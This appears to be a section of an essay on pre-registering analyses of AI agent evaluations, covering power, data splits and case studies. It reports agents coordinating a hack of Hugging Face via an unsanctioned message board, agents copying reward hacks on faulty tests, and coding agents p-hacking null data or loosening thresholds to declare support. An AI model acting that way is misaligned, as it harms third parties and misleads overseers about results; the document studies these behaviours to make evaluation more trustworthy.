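The strongest objection to fixing the analysis in advance comes from incidents in which agents do something the evaluator did not anticipate. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand what the agents had done (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). METR (2026) estimates that the investigation used roughly $400,000 in API credits. A rubric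 written that spring might have covered deleted files and leaked passwords, but probably not agents joining an attack through a message board. An evaluator who had promised to apply only that rubric could have missed the most important behaviour in the logs.

This is a good reason to allow further reading, and pre-registration does allow it. In Vaccaro's template, researchers label each analysis as confirmatory (it tests a hypothesis stated in advance) or exploratory (it generates new hypotheses). Evaluators can also report an incident without a significance test. A plan matters once they make claims about how often agents behave that way, which agent does so more, or why.

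### A study of 465 pull requests

*CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026) examines whether agents use more tokens to review badly structured code. The study used 465 pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) that coding agents had written in 246 repositories. Four review agents and one fixing agent processed each request once with each of three language models. CodeHealth is a commercial score from 1 to 10 for code quality. One of the researchers works for the company that sells it, so committing to the analysis in advance is more valuable than usual.

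The public registration fixed the sample, the agents' prompts, the statistical model and a rule for success. The rule required higher CodeHealth to be associated with lower token use for all three models, and at least two of the three 95% intervals to exclude zero. Two failed pilots had shown how easily the choice of sample could produce misleading results. In the first, healthy code came mostly in small pull requests, which produced a correlation of −0.68 between quality and the reviewers' token use. In the second, 12 of the 13 unhealthy examples came from one repository.

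The main prediction held. Each additional point of CodeHealth was associated with 6.1%, 4.8% and 3.5% fewer tokens for the three models, and all three intervals excluded zero. The researchers also predicted that duplicated code would make fixes take more tokens, but this prediction failed for every model. Readers know about this failure because the researchers had committed to the test beforehand, as with Gringras's failed predictions about scaffolds.

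The review agents started the day before the researchers filed the registration, and by the time of filing one model had finished reviewing 241 pull requests and another 84. The researchers report that nobody had read the token counts by then and that the fixing stage had not begun. But the registration wrongly stated that the agents had not yet run on the sample, and the researchers corrected this in a public note a month later.

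Two days after filing the plan, the researchers also filed an amendment about a defect in the agents' tools. A single tool call could return up to 11.3 million characters, which inflated the token counts. They stopped the study, repaired the tools and collected all 67 affected pull requests again. If the plan had allowed no changes, they would have had to keep the faulty data.

The researchers also ran 42 exploratory tests and corrected them as one family. The most important one added file size to an analysis that had adjusted only for the number of changed lines, and the effect of CodeHealth became indistinguishable from zero for all three models. The researchers interpret file size as the route by which poor code raises costs, although their data cannot separate the two. The registered result still stands, but the exploratory one is more useful to a manager deciding what to refactor, because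 raising the CodeHealth score without shrinking the files may not reduce costs.

Gullstrand Heander and colleagues name low power as the main threat to their statistical conclusions. Based on their pilot estimates, they needed between 711 and 1,516 pull requests, depending on the model, but could find only 465. Their weakest result, for Claude Sonnet 5, is an estimate of 3.5% with an interval from 0.1% to 6.8%. If the true effect is 3.5%, an identical study would reach significance only about 53% of the time. Registering the analysis in advance protects against choosing a convenient test, but it does not increase power.

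They also refused to combine the three models' results, because a pull request that is expensive for one model tends to be expensive for the others. In the pilot data, the correlation within a pull request was 0.581. With three rows per pull request, the 135 rows therefore carry about as much information as 62 independent ones. Treating the rows as independent gave p = 0.044, but that analysis would have been invalid even if they had registered it in advance. Grouping the rows by pull request gave p = 0.19, and grouping them by repository gave p = 0.25.

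### Seventeen experiments on cheating

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied whether agents copy cheating from one another. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that it could pass only by breaking the rules. In most experiments, it could also see a record of its teammates' submissions. All 17 experiments were pre-registered. They used 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it played.

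Before each experiment, Vaid committed a protocol with the design, sample size, main outcome, comparisons, analysis code and a prediction interval for each hypothesis. Vaid ran many small studies, so surprises in one could be tested in another. In Experiment 2, 33% of agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty, although only 7% had cheated when working alone. In Experiment 3, Vaid traced this to a sentence telling teams that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Single agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, and team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68.

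Vaid deviated from the planned analysis by revising the program that detected cheating, which had a precision of only 0.78 in Experiment 1. The revised program had a precision of at least 0.994 in Experiments 2 to 7. The protocols also contain dated amendments made during the experiments, with reasons.

Vaid planned the exploratory pooled analysis after the experiments but before fitting the first pooled model. In that analysis, seeing a teammate's accepted cheat multiplied the odds of cheating by 119. A second way of combining the experiments gave 63. Both methods support the conclusion that seeing an accepted cheat greatly raises the odds of cheating, but the exact figure depends on the method. Vaid treats only the tests within each experiment as confirmatory.

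Having many agents also did not guarantee high power. Vaid compared clustered networks, in which an agent's neighbours were connected to each other, with networks that had random links. Cheating reached 26% of agents in the clustered networks and 34% in the random ones, but Vaid notes that the design had little power to detect this difference. The experiment had 9,167 agents but only 12 networks, and agents in the same network influence one another.

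### Proving when a plan was written

Vaid's protocols are in a project repository that will become public when the article is published, so readers cannot yet check their wording or dates. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, also froze a plan in a private repository and acknowledges that the repository's history gives weaker assurance than a public registration. By contrast, the 2026 pilot study *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* did not complete the freezing procedure in its own registration and reports its measurements as exploratory.

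Researchers who want to keep a plan private can publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) committed to its rubrics, judge settings and sample this way before the evaluation. When the researchers later release the file, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. The hash proves the plan's date only if the researchers posted it somewhere that records the time independently.

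Plans usually change, so a record of changes matters almost as much as the plan. Li logged each change and what data had been seen by then. For example, one provider stopped returning verdicts from Claude Opus 5.5 after 7,653 of 8,750 cases. Li reduced the main analysis from four judges to three before reading any verdicts on those cases, so the results could not have influenced that choice. Li made other changes after knowing some results, and readers can treat those with more caution.

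### What an Analysis Plan records

Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) describes a tool that records an analysis of trajectories in enough detail for someone else to check it. Coding agents now do much of this analysis, and they can misread data, make unjustified assumptions or pick misleading examples. Transluce built the tool because these mistakes are hard to find in long logs.

An Analysis Plan is a Python script, usually written by a coding agent, with two kinds of steps. A query step selects, groups or counts data. A reading step gives each selected item to a language model with a prompt, such as a rubric for cheating. Later steps can use the results of earlier ones. In Transluce's demonstration, a query selects 200 solved runs from SWE-rebench, a software benchmark, and a reading step scores each for signs of cheating. A person can inspect the steps and approve the readings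 before they run.

Readers of the demonstration can see that it covers only solved runs, so it cannot show how often agents cheat and still fail. Anyone with access can also rerun the script. However, according to Transluce's documentation, unchanged steps reuse their stored results, so an ordinary rerun does not test whether the judge would give the same labels again.

A complete record of one analysis does not show that the evaluator chose it in advance. In the earlier example, agent A fails 4 points less often than B if borderline cases count, and 6 points more often if they do not. An evaluator could try the first rubric, dislike the answer, switch to the second and publish only that plan. Every step in it would be accurate and repeatable. Users of the tool usually add steps after seeing earlier results, which suits exploration. Transluce advises that asking a model to compare two other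 models helps propose hypotheses but not validate them.

The same script can serve as a pre-registration with little extra work. The evaluator finishes the script using one collection of trajectories, publishes a hash of the script, then changes only the collection's identifier and runs it on trajectories that nobody has read.

### Exploring one half and testing the other

A two-stage design leaves room for surprises and still gives a fair test:

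1. Divide the tasks at random into two halves before anyone reads a trajectory. Seal the second half, including its scores, from people and AI assistants alike.
2. Explore the first half freely. Read runs, rewrite the rubric and try different specifications.
3. Choose one main hypothesis, or a short list, and calculate whether the second half has enough power to test it.
4. Freeze the judge model, rubric, threshold, timeout rule, statistical test and the result that would count as support. Publish the plan or its fingerprint.
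5. Run the frozen analysis once on the second half and report the result, whatever it is.
6. Read the second half for anything unexpected. Report serious incidents at once, and label new explanations as exploratory.

If the agents are still available and runs are affordable, the evaluator can explore all the existing tasks and use new ones for the test.

Holding out half the tasks for testing reduces statistical power. Suppose agents A and B each attempt 200 tasks once, and a behaviour occurs in 20% of A's runs and 10% of B's. Assuming the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.25/200), or 3.5 percentage points, on all 200 tasks and √(0.25/100), or 5.0 points, on 100 held-out tasks. Power falls from 81% to 52%.

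To compare this loss with the risk of an untested finding, suppose the evaluator considers 20 behaviours. Two really differ by 10 points, and the other 18 do not differ.

| Procedure | Real differences found, on average (of 2) | False findings, on average (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Test all 20 on 200 tasks, no correction | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Test all 20 on 200 tasks, Bonferroni correction | 0.8 | under 0.05 |
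| Explore 100 tasks, test what was significant on the other 100 | 0.5 | under 0.05 |
| Explore 200 tasks, test what was significant on 200 new ones | 1.3 | under 0.05 |

Without a second test, more than a third of the significant findings are false. The share is higher still if the evaluator chose the 20 behaviours because they looked different in these runs. Splitting the data removes nearly all the false findings, but also most of the real ones.

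The Bonferroni correction detects more real differences than the split, so an evaluator who can list the 20 behaviours in advance should keep all 200 tasks together. But someone who reads logs adds behaviours along the way and keeps changing the rubric, so there is no fixed number of tests to correct for. Sealing half the tasks is then worth the loss of power if the claim matters. If power would be too low, the evaluator can publish the claim as a hypothesis and leave the test to a later study.

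### Why the split must be by task

Suppose each agent attempted every task ten times. Putting five of those attempts in each half would keep all 200 tasks in both, so if A happens to do badly on a few unusual tasks, those tasks will make it look worse in both halves.

The size of this problem depends on ρ, the share of the variance in the difference between the agents that comes from the choice of task. With m attempts per task in each half, the correlation between the two halves is

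r = mρ/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, r is 0.83. If the agents are equally safe across all tasks of this kind, a significant difference in the first half will also be significant in the same direction in the second half about 48% of the time. If the two halves used separate tasks, this would happen only 2.5% of the time. A split by trajectory can still show that a difference holds on these 200 tasks, but not that it holds on others.

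Related tasks should stay together too. If ten tasks come from one software project, all ten belong in the same half.

Li's study shows the difference between testing a finding on new agents and testing it on new tasks. Li noticed two patterns in data on web agents and registered them as predictions for coding data before anyone had read the verdicts. As predicted, judges wrongly accepted more failed patches from more capable agents, but the other pattern reversed direction from one domain to the other. Li then found the first pattern again with a different scaffold, but does not call this a replication on new tasks because it used the same 250 coding tasks.

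### When another analysis costs almost nothing

AI assistants make it easy to try many analyses and report one. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four frontier agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time. Some corrected their p-values for multiple tests, but this did not solve the problem because they had chosen which tests to count after seeing the data.

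Logging every attempted analysis would expose the simplest abuse, in which an assistant runs fifty analyses and the evaluator publishes only one. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes auditing completed sessions for searches across metrics or time windows, exclusions added after the results, and experiments extended after someone saw interim results.

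A log cannot show analyses that someone ran elsewhere, or choices that someone made without running the alternatives. For example, an assistant might look at the timeouts, see which rule for handling them favours its client's agent, and run only that one, so the log would contain a single analysis.

A log also doesn't prevent a generous reading of the results. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?*, researchers told agents to choose the defensible analysis that best matched a hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates changed little, but it became more willing to declare support, and in one run it loosened the threshold to accept p = 0.10. A plan fixed in advance therefore needs to include the rule for deciding whether the results support the hypothesis.

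Readers also have to look at the alternative analyses. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) found that its 48 participants rarely proposed different analyses after seeing an agent's result, but relied less on an extreme result when the display included other analyses. A summary of the analyses the assistant tried should therefore appear beside the main result, not only in a log file.

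Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that does not require counting attempts. They rerun the assistant on many subsamples of the data and measure how its choice of analysis changes. Let λ be the probability that the assistant chooses the published analysis when that analysis gives a p-value at least as small as the original, divided by its overall probability of choosing that analysis. By Bayes' rule, the corrected p-value is λ × p. If favourable results double the chance of selection, λ is 2 and a p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06. In their simulations, the correction brought the false positive rate close to the intended 5%.

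For trajectories, the subsamples would have to consist of whole tasks, and each rerun might need new judge labels if the assistant rewrites the rubric. The method also assumes that the instructions were fixed independently of the data, so it cannot correct for a person who reads a disappointing answer and asks the assistant to try again. A sealed set of tasks keeps both the person and the assistant from tailoring the analysis to its trajectories, because neither has seen them.
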